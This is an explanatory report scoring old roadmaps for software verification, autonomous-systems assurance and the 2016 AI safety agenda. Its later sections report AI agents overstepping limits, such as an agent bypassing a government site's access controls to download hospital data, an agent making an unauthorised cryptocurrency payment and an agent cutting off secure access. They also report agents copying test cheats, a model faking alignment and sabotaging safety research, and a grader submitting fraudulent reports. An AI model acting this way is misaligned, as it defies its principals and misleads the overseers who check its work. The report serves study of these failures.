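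Independent testing provided good evidence that CompCert's proof was worth having. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs. Every compiler mistranslated some of them, but CompCert's errors were all in parts that its developers had not yet verified.

### How the targets turned out

| Target | Due | At the due date | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
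| A verifying compiler is a standard tool in a widely used toolset | About 2020 | Missed | Missed; such tools remain specialist |
| A comprehensive theory of programming | 2022 | Partly met; several theories cover most features | Partly met |
| One coherent set of tools | 2022 | Missed; many separate tools, some sharing Z3 | Missed |
| Verified programs replace unverified ones | 2022 | Met for a few kinds, such as cryptographic code | Met for more kinds |
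| A million lines of verified code in a shared repository | 2022 (first 2025) | Missed | Missed as planned; perhaps passed elsewhere for crash-freedom alone |

The repository existed, but it never became the central collection that the plan required. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues described the first projects for it in a survey of industrial practice. Private code verified at the lowest levels may have passed a million lines well before 2022, since aerospace companies were already running analysers like Astrée, but nobody outside those companies can add up the total.

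Industrial use of formal methods did grow. Woodcock named nine organisations that used them in 2002 and about fifty in 2019, including Amazon, Apple, Intel and Facebook. A listed organisation may have only one specialist team using them, so the list is weak evidence of how much of a company's software has a proof. The clearest successes are small pieces of code that many people depend on. By 2019 Google's Chrome browser was using arithmetic routines for encryption that MIT researchers had generated together with proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company is now rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, in the language Rust and verifying them in Lean.

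Rust's compiler is probably the closest thing in everyday use to the one Hoare proposed. It rejects most programs that could misuse memory, but it doesn't check whether a program does what it is meant to do. Hoare mentioned designing a new language to support verification, but left that for a different grand challenge.

### Why verification spread slowly

The proofs take too much work for most software. Better solvers reduced the work but did not remove it. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, finds many proofs automatically, but its developers report that users often still have to supply loop invariants and other annotations. Few programmers have learned to write these. When a company changes its program, someone may also have to repair the proof.

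Hoare had anticipated weak demand for verified software. He wrote that some errors are so rare that they aren't worth correcting, and that testing is often good enough for the details of an interface. A company that can send its customers a correction overnight has little reason to spend years on a proof. An aircraft maker has more reason to, as does the supplier of a cryptographic library, where one mistake can expose millions of people.

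The other obstacle was specifying what a program should do, which the 2007 manifesto describes as a particularly difficult task that programmers had little training for. In 2003, Hoare had predicted that the only limit on the compiler's use would be whether a complete definition of correctness was worth the effort of producing it. That was too optimistic for the next twenty years, because proofs took a lot of work even for people who had a good specification.

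### Proofs by language models

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. A language model proposes a proof, and a small, trusted checker either accepts it or returns an error, after which the model tries again. The model's mistakes waste time, but the checker doesn't accept them. Earlier that year, the vericoding benchmark had tested language models on more than 12,000 specifications. The models wrote a program with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, where the solver does less of the proving.

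Those scores are over a year old, and the projects of 2026 are much larger than benchmark tasks. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, reported that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified part of the Move language with Claude in 27 working days. The proof was 39,000 lines long, and the estimate for doing it without AI was five to six months. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies, while Claude handled repairs and routine cases.

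By October 2026, people were doing much less of the verification work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), which is 900 times the length of seL4's. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

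The Anthropic team got its specifications from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random data to see whether it crashes. The team converted each test into a statement that no input crashes the program, and Claude proved the statement. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, this exposed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

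According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, whereas most computers and phones use other chips. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, but crash-freedom is one of the levels Hoare and Misra recognised. OpenNET gives about 18,000 instructions per program, so 239 entry points would come to roughly four million instructions. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, and programs from the same library share code, so this may or may not amount to a million separate lines.

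Nobody in the initiative seems to have foreseen this route. Hoare and Misra listed the techniques they expected to automate proof, including proof search, model checking and constraint solving, but not machine learning. Hoare also doubted that industry would build a verifying compiler, but companies have done most of the recent work. The initiative was still right to invest in proof checkers, because the models would be far less useful without one to reject their errors. Rocq, the system that checked Anthropic's proofs, is the one CompCert's developers used when it was called Coq.

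### Whether the specification is now the harder part

Once a model can write the proof, the remaining human task is to make sure it proves the right property. If the postcondition of the three-line program were only *s* ≥ 0, a program that always set *s* to 0 would satisfy it.

Real specifications can have similar gaps. In an example from de Moura, an AI proved a one-line theorem about its own Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression program, showing that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. This theorem alone does not rule out a program that copies every file unchanged. Claude's proof about the Linux version of zlib is stronger in this respect, because it shows that the code follows the published standard.

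Mathematicians have met the same problem on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, and about 45% came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, so the computer has not checked the main result. OpenAI had promised formalisations of "many of the proofs" in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so the gaps are incomplete work rather than a false claim, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily think the computer had checked every main result.

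Xena's simplest example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because it doesn't exclude zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert notices this at once. It is much harder to check the statement behind a recent AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked them all. Proof checkers can also have bugs, and Lean had one in 2026 that could have let an invalid proof through.

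For a compression standard or a cryptographic protocol, people have already written down what the software should do, and until recently the hard part was finding the proof. For most other programs, specification is now the harder part, because nobody has a precise account of what a good word processor or a helpful assistant does. Writing specifications also takes human attention, which is no more plentiful than before. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, all Lean specialists, welcome AI's help but warn that a rushed effort to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

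### The trustworthy-computing challenges of 2003

Some goals cannot be specified at all. The Computing Research Association's conference on trustworthy computing set four challenges in the same year as Hoare's proposal, and Regli and colleagues summarise them.

| Challenge | Deadline | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| End denial-of-service attacks | Ten years | Yes |
| Create principles, tools and methods for running critical infrastructure and supporting democratic institutions | None | Hardly |
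| Let ordinary users manage their security and privacy | None | Only with an agreed test |
| Manage the risks of computer systems as rigorously as financial risk | Ten years | Partly |

In 2025 Richard DeMillo and Eugene Spafford published a retrospective in which they asked the original participants how the challenges had fared. The conclusion was that the field had met none of them. Denial-of-service attacks had grown far larger, and in September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported blocking one of 22 terabits per second. The comparison with finance was also weakened when the banks' risk models failed in the crisis of 2008.

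The reasons the retrospective gave were that the participants had underestimated how fast technology would change and how capable attackers would become, worded some challenges subjectively, and not understood the areas where people would use the systems. These challenges differ from Hoare's because an attacker who fails one way can try another, whereas a proof about a fixed program stays valid. The participants also found considerable progress, such as better ways to build trustworthy systems from insecure parts.

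Authors rarely assess their own roadmaps, and when they do, they tend to choose more favourable measures. Woodcock's 2019 review of the verification challenge lists fellowships, 190,000 paper downloads and the £2.3 billion value of a spectrum auction, but not the number of verified lines of code, the measure Hoare and Misra had chosen. The security researchers' assessment is less flattering but more useful, because they judged themselves against the goals they had set.

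## Roadmaps for verifying autonomous systems

Claude could prove that a compression program follows its published standard because people had already written the standard. Nobody has written a standard for recognising a pedestrian. A driverless car has to recognise a child in a costume, a man in a wheelchair and a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole, but ignore a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus. People can give examples of pedestrians, but they can't define one in terms of pixels, as a proof would require.

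Engineers train a neural network on labelled images. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the EU, explained the consequences in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (February 2020). In ordinary aircraft software, engineers can trace each piece of code back to a written requirement, but a trained network's behaviour comes from its data. A gap in the data can therefore make the network behave wrongly without leaving a visible mistake in the code. EASA gives the example of a network that told wolves from dogs fairly accurately by checking for snow in the background.

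The environment is also hard to specify. Engineers often verify a system against a model of its environment, but Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that nobody can model what they haven't thought of. Their paper is the consensus view of a working group in the IEEE's robotics society.

### A proof about a small neural network

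Researchers can still prove some properties of a trained network. The most common is local robustness, which means that changing each part of a given input by at most a stated amount does not change the label the network assigns.

Take a network whose two inputs are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 to 1:

```
h1 = max(0, 2*x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
s  = h1 - h2 - 0.5
```

It outputs "pedestrian" if *s* is above zero. For the input (0.8, 0.4), *s* is 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the label is "pedestrian". Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1.

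1. *x1* lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and *x2* between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. 2*x1* − *x2* is at least 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so *h1* is at least 0.9.
3. *x2* − *x1* is at most 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so *h2* is 0.
4. *s* is at least 0.9 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the label can't change.

At a distance of 0.3 the property is false, because the input (0.5, 0.7) gives *s* = −0.4.

In this proof, *h2* stays at zero. In a larger network, many units could be either zero or positive within the allowed distance, and an exact verifier may have to consider every combination. With 300 such units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, although good verifiers can rule out most of them in large groups.

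In 2017 researchers at Stanford verified properties of networks with 300 hidden units from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The networks had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state useful properties, such as that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Verifiers have since become much more powerful, and by 2022 their annual competition included image classifiers with millions of parameters, one of them with 138 million. But the tests on large networks usually allow only tiny changes to the image, such as 1/255 of the brightness range for each pixel, or changes to a few pixels. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) still warned about how well such formal methods scale.

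Scaling up this kind of proof would not make a car safe. The proof shows that the label stays the same, which doesn't help if the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a post. It also covers only images very close to the original, and a single step by the pedestrian changes thousands of pixels by far more than 1/255.

The car also has to act on the label. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a car must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. To follow it, the car must recognise the person, decide to stop and brake hard enough. Engineers specify these steps in different terms, so proving each step correct doesn't automatically prove that the car will follow the rule.

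### The Air Force's warning of 2010

The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010) named verification as a main obstacle to autonomy. Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, argued that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but could not certify more than low levels of autonomy, because testers could try only an insignificant fraction of the possible inputs. He also warned that adversaries might gain an advantage by fielding highly autonomous systems without certifying them.

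Dahm thought that verification might take "a decade or more to solve". Sixteen years later it is still unsolved. This fits the forecast, but the words "or more" meant that no delay could have proved it wrong.

Two other parts of the report are easier to score because they set dates. One of its grand challenges called for a 2017 demonstration of software that could take over some battle management, deployment planning and logistics, together with general methods for estimating how far to trust it. The report also considered only capabilities whose underlying technology could credibly be ready by 2020, and its list included "trusted, adaptive, flexibly-autonomous systems". Both dates passed without a general verification method. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop, that the assurance of autonomous systems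 "remains unresolved".

Autonomous systems became more capable anyway. In 2023, software trained with machine learning flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one. The Air Force still relied on people for assurance, and safety pilots aboard the modified F-16 could take over from the software.

The warning about adversaries was partly right. Russia has used small drones that have nothing like an aircraft certificate and can steer themselves to a target after losing their radio link. But Ukraine has done the same, which suggests that the pressure of war matters more than which side a country is on.

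### The Pentagon's strategy of 2015

By November 2015 testing and verification was one of four priority areas for autonomy research across the American armed services, as the U.S. Air Force (2015) told Congress. The Pentagon's working group on the subject published an investment strategy that year, covering research up to 2018. It had five goals:

- better tools for writing requirements
- design methods that produce evidence as engineers build the system
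- evidence that accumulates from one stage of testing to the next
- software that predicts failures and recovers from them during operation
- structured arguments that a system is safe

These goals are directions for spending, so there is no clear point at which they are met. The approaches they cover have held up better than the general method the Air Force wanted in 2010, since engineers now use most of them in some form.

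### Europe's dates for aircraft

EASA sorts uses of AI into levels by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a pilot or controller, Level 2 systems work in a team with a person who oversees them, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. The agency set dates for its own guidance and published the industry's forecasts for approvals.

| Milestone | 2020 roadmap | 2023 roadmap | By autumn 2026 |
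|---|---|---|---|
| First guidance for Level 1 | 2021 | Already published | Met in December 2021 |
| First guidance for Level 2 | 2022 | 2023 | Draft in February 2023, published in March 2024 |
| First guidance for Level 3 | 2024 | 2025 | Draft in June 2026 |
| Final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | 2026 | Unfinished; first proposed rules in November 2025 |
| First approvals | 2025 | 2025, for Level 1 | Probably late |
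| Airliners with a single pilot | 2030 | 2035 | Not due |
| Autonomous airliners | 2035 | After 2050 | Not due |

The guidance for the higher levels has slipped by one or two years, and the final version for Levels 1 and 2 will probably miss its 2026 date too. In September, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed rules or issued a second set for particular areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

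It is harder to judge whether the predicted first approval happened. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager said in October 2024 that the framework was ready for a Level 1 approval in 2025. Two years later, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described AI assistance for aircrew as something that companies were exploring. The paper covers guidance, proposed rules and research but doesn't mention an approved system. It isn't a register of approvals, so the omission doesn't prove that there were none, but EASA would probably have mentioned a first approval.

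The long-range forecasts moved much further. In a little over three years, the date for single-pilot airliners slipped by five years and the date for autonomous ones by at least fifteen. EASA said in 2023 that the original dates came from major manufacturers and that it had always expected to adjust them. It also said those dates had led it to set an "aggressive" schedule for its own guidance. This is plausible, since the Level 1 guidance came out on time, but an airline that had planned its pilot recruitment around the 2020 dates would have been badly misled. To its credit, EASA labelled the new date of 2035 a prediction rather than a formal target, which few roadmaps do.

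The 2020 roadmap concentrated on machine learning, but by 2023 EASA had added systems built on explicit rules and logic, partly because some applicants were returning to them to meet the safety standards. Conventional software had already achieved a good deal. In 2020 American regulators approved Garmin's Autoland, which can land a light aircraft without machine learning if the pilot becomes incapacitated.

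### The same problems in 2024 and 2026

The Pentagon's autonomy group lists four testing challenges on the Defense Innovation Marketplace, a website for defence contractors: the explosion in the number of possible states, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour, and communication between people and machines. The first matches the Air Force's 2010 complaint, and Leahy and colleagues repeat it in 2024, writing that the variety of situations rules out exhaustive testing as the main method. Unpredictable environments also appear in the 2024 paper and the 2026 report.

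Verifying systems that keep learning after approval is another problem that has not changed. The Air Force wanted methods for "highly adaptive" systems. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system might one day update its own verification, but then someone would have to verify the part that does the updating. In 2020, EASA called learning during operation incompatible with its certification processes, and it used the same words in 2023.

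The later documents give more attention to requirements. Leahy and colleagues want ways to turn legal, ethical and social expectations into specifications that engineers can check. They also want systems to detect when their model of the world is no longer accurate. In 2010 the Air Force listed neural networks among the techniques that might make autonomous decisions possible. By 2024 the IEEE group was calling verifying decisions that depend on opaque AI an unsolved problem.

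The agreement between the two recent documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the nine people who wrote the IEEE paper also took part in the workshop, as did Jim Woodcock of the verified software challenge. Farrell and colleagues add that for some of the challenges, academics already have good techniques that industry seldom uses, so more research may not be what those problems need most.

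Neither set of challenges is easy to turn into a forecast. The IEEE group ranked its recommendations by how soon usable solutions were likely to appear, but gave no dates because it expected progress to vary widely between industries. Anyone scoring the ranking will eventually be able to check whether solutions appeared in the predicted order, but not whether they appeared on time.

### What regulators and companies used instead

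Leahy and colleagues think it is essential to be able to verify autonomous systems before they enter daily life. Driverless taxis entered service before this was possible, partly because of how the law treats cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covers the quality of driving software. By contrast, a regulator must approve an aircraft's design before an airline can carry passengers in it. Neither industry has a general verification method, so engineers in both mostly combine four partial ones.

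The simplest way to make an autonomous system easier to verify is to restrict where and when it operates. The company Daedalean developed a camera system that finds the runway and guides the pilot towards it, much as a radio landing beam does. AIN (2024) reported that the system is for private aircraft landing on hard runways by day in good visibility. The developers need evidence only for those conditions, just as Waymo needs it only for the districts and weather in which it drives. But a person or other software has to notice when the conditions no longer hold.

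Runtime monitors are small programs that check a system's behaviour while it operates. Engineers can often specify a monitor precisely even when they can't specify the network it checks, so they can apply the methods for proving conventional software correct to the monitor. In one case study that Farrell and colleagues describe, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, covering matters such as collisions and grip force. They then deliberately introduced faults, and the monitors detected them. Trials with a real arm also exposed limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

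A monitor can only check what it can measure, and detecting a problem is easier than choosing what to do next. Leahy and colleagues imagine a monitor that notices a car's brakes weakening. The car could brake earlier, avoid difficult roads or stop, and the monitor alone can't determine which is best. Pulling over was the wrong fallback for the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco.

Companies also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence such as a test or a proof. Engineers assessing a drone that inspects mines, where satellite positioning doesn't work, identified hazards such as hitting the mine's equipment or starting a fire. They gathered evidence that the drone could retrace its path and land safely if it lost its signal.

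A safety case makes the gaps in an argument easier to find, but only if someone looks for them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they had assumed that the aircraft was safe.

The fourth method is to collect data from real operations. Leahy and colleagues use the example of requiring fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. By the 3/*p* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million accident-free hours. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day could do it in 300 days, although the public would share the road with an unverified system in the meantime.

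The same approach is impractical for airliners. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours to show. All the world's airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so they would need decades. Aircraft makers therefore have to rely much more on evidence from design and analysis, which is the hardest kind to produce for learned systems.

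## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, the research agenda of 2016

Five years before EASA published its first plan for certifying learned systems, AI researchers were already listing ways such systems could go wrong. A conference in January 2015 led to an open letter, which more than 8,000 people signed, and to a paper on what to study. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical work into four areas:

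- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** ensuring that a system which meets its requirements doesn't still behave badly.
- **Security:** stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** letting people correct a system after it has started operating.

One example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible. It can do this by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and collecting the same dirt. An engineer could prove that the robot meets its requirement even though the floor would never be clean.

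The paper also covers jobs, law, privacy and autonomous weapons, along with longer-term questions such as how to build a system that won't resist being switched off. It gives no dates, order or tests of success, so little in it can be scored. However, its warning that people would probably use AI in cyberattacks and its proposal for research on "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave both look well chosen.

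*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offered a shorter list the following year. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote only about accidents, in which a system does harm that its designer did not intend. They wanted problems people could start experimenting on at once, and thought that arguments about superintelligent machines often lacked precision. They explained each problem using a fictional office-cleaning robot.

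| Problem | How the robot fails | A first experiment they proposed | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that route is quicker | Moving a block among many vases | Solved only in toy worlds |
| Reward hacking | It covers a mess so that it no longer sees it | Simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own senses | Unsolved |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away someone's phone because nobody can check every decision | Learning video games from very few rewards | Largely solved for work that people can judge; open for harder work |
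| Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop in an electrical socket | Varied toy worlds with avoidable catastrophes | Solved in some toy worlds; failures in real training |
| Distributional shift | It washes an office pet with soap | A speech recogniser that knows when it is unsure | Better performance; unreliable confidence |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives no dates, but it proposes experiments, so it is easier to check. Researchers ran versions of several of these experiments within about two years, mostly in simple simulated environments. The problems have proved much harder to solve outside those environments.

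### Side effects and the impact penalty

An agent here is a program that chooses actions to earn a numerical reward. If it earns reward only for moving a box, nothing in the reward discourages it from breaking a vase in its path. The designer can lower the reward for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else in the room that the agent should leave alone.

Amodei and colleagues' main suggestion was to charge the agent for changing its surroundings at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

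*R* = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the action, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures the difference between the two states, and *β* sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable *β*, the robot walks around the vase, because the detour reduces the reward only slightly. A robot that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

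The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for its task and *β* is 2. Let *d* be 1 in any minute when an object is whole in one state but eaten or broken in the other, and 0 otherwise.

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot crossing a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a customer. If the customer eats the sushi before the robot finishes, the robot earns 10 for its task but loses 2 because the world has changed from the baseline. If the robot takes the dish off the belt first, nobody eats the sushi and the robot keeps all 10, so the penalty gives it an incentive to take the customer's food.

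A better baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot no longer gains by interfering. But suppose the robot earns 10 points for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the robot loses 2 points for every minute that the vase stays whole. If the vase stays whole for five minutes, the robot scores 10 − 10 = 0. If the robot rescues the vase and lets it break a minute later, it scores 10 − 2 = 8.

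Amodei and colleagues had anticipated the sushi problem, warning that a penalty based on the starting state would make an agent resist changes made by anyone else. To deal with the vase as well, Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the robot was penalized for the rescue only once. They also simulated what would happen next in both cases, because putting a vase on a moving belt does no damage until later. Finally, they changed *d* to measure how many possible states of the world the robot had put out of reach, so that breaking a hundred vases brought a larger penalty than breaking one.

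This combination avoided the bad behaviour in their small grid worlds, but they did not present it as a complete solution. A computer can list every state of a grid with a few dozen squares, but not every state of an office.

Language models changed the problem, because a model trained on much of the internet has already learned that people value vases, and its designers can simply tell it to be careful. Companies now rely mainly on such instructions, further training and limits on what an agent can access. But a model may correctly identify an action as harmful and take it anyway. In an example from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 365 tasks, a manager wrongly blames a working security certificate for a fault. The agent recognises that removing the certificate's link to the site would cut off secure access, then removes the link and causes an outage.

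OpenAI has published more serious cases. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company had described 19 by mid-October, most from May or June. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency that its testers had not given it. Both agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether to go ahead.

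These cases only partly fit the 2016 description, because the agents overstepped their permission to finish the task, whereas the robot knocks over the vase because it is in the way. An impact penalty might not have stopped the download, since copying data leaves the original unchanged. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and a failure rate can't be calculated from the 19 cases without knowing how many tasks its agents attempted. But the cases show that a leading company could not reliably keep its agents within their instructions.

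### Reward hacking

If a cleaning robot is rewarded for using bleach because it uses more when it cleans more, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues traced such failures, called reward hacking, to general causes such as measures that only roughly track the goal and agents that can tamper with the measurement. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex.

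*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed ten possible remedies for reward hacking and described a full solution as very difficult. One remedy, "careful engineering", is now routine. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes the training of coding agents, reports that models copied the official fix for a bug from a project's version history. The developers removed the history and spare copies of the code, and protected the test files. These measures close known loopholes, but the next model may find others.

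Another remedy was the "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that an honest agent would leave alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used something very similar to study whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Some agents could also see a record of what their teammates had submitted. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, four-fifths of them using a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The main results for that model were:

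| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who saw a cheat still copied it. This weakens the case for another proposal from 2016, that AI systems with different objectives should check one another, because a reviewer can keep bad code out of the product and still leave an example for other agents to follow. A warning from an honest teammate worked better, cutting the number of cheats in one experiment from 54 in 84 to 18, although it did much less once the system had accepted the cheat.

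The tendency also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

The models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time, so the behaviour is not inevitable. The experiments don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem had a test that honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

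Models that learn to cheat during training may also misbehave in other ways. In a 2025 laboratory study, researchers from Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave elsewhere. It pretended to share its trainers' aims in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases on another. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it cheated just as often but misbehaved much less elsewhere. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the study, the blogger thezvi expects this method to work on more capable models, though not fully on very advanced ones.

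Teaching a model good values beforehand did not solve the problem either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models given "character training" still learned to cheat when the training tasks rewarded cheating. Ten years on, developers are better at detecting reward hacking and limiting the damage, but they have no general method for preventing it.

### Human feedback and learned rewards

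Suppose the true measure of a cleaning robot's work is how satisfied the owner would be after inspecting the office for several hours. The owner can't do that after every attempt, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed giving the agent its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and training a second model to predict the reward on the rest. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both co-written the 2016 paper, made this work with human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

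The method needs a way to turn choices into numbers. A reward model gives each clip a score, and predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. With a three-point lead it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

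OpenAI later used the same idea to make language models follow instructions, in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings.
3. The language model practises on new requests, and training favours answers that the reward model scores highly.

The third step also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step. Without it, the language model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The penalty has much the same form as the one for side effects, but its baseline is the model's earlier behaviour, which is far easier to compute than the state of an office.

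OpenAI published this method for language models in early 2022 and released ChatGPT, which used it, that November. Other companies adopted similar methods. This is the agenda's best result, because it was right about the problem, the general solution and even the choice of video games as a test. But Christiano, Amodei and John Schulman, who all co-wrote the 2016 paper, helped develop the method, so they were partly predicting their own work.

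The solution is limited by how well people can judge the work. In the 2016 example, the true judgement took effort to get but was trustworthy, because the owner could always inspect the office. But people can't always tell whether a long proof or a large program is correct, however much time they spend on it. They also like answers that agree with them, and Vaid cites research showing that models trained on people's preferences tend to adopt the user's views. "Scalable oversight" now usually refers to this harder problem of supervising work that people can't fully check.

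Developers increasingly use AI models as graders, which saves human time but adds another system that can fail. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's automated grader did not consistently flag the unauthorised access and marked some of the agent's responses as correct. Forlini reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, suspects that graders had rewarded successful cheating by OpenAI's agents in earlier training, which would have made the agents more likely to cheat again. In another case, from October 2026, the grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

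### Learning safely and coping with the unfamiliar

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting it learn from human demonstrations, practise in simulation, or experiment only where nothing could go badly wrong. They pointed out that a little knowledge helps a great deal in choosing the safer option, such as learning about tigers by buying a book rather than a tiger.

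Language models start with that kind of knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind published a set of small test worlds, including an island where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested four language models on the island game without training them on it. They averaged between 43.7 and 46 points, and the estimated maximum was about 45.

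Real training has been less safe. Some of OpenAI's agents did unauthorised things on the live internet during training or testing, and the company has since blocked models from reaching the internet at those stages. The 2016 agenda had recommended this approach, which it called "bounded exploration", but OpenAI applied it fully only after these incidents.

Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on. Amodei and colleagues wanted such a system to perform well in the new conditions and to recognise when it was performing badly.

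One statistical remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. If noisy recordings make up 10% of a speech recogniser's training data but 50% of its input in use, each noisy example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clean one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. This assumes that the right transcript for a given sound stays the same. It also can't make up for anything missing from the training data, so it wouldn't help the cleaning robot deal with pets if its training data included none.

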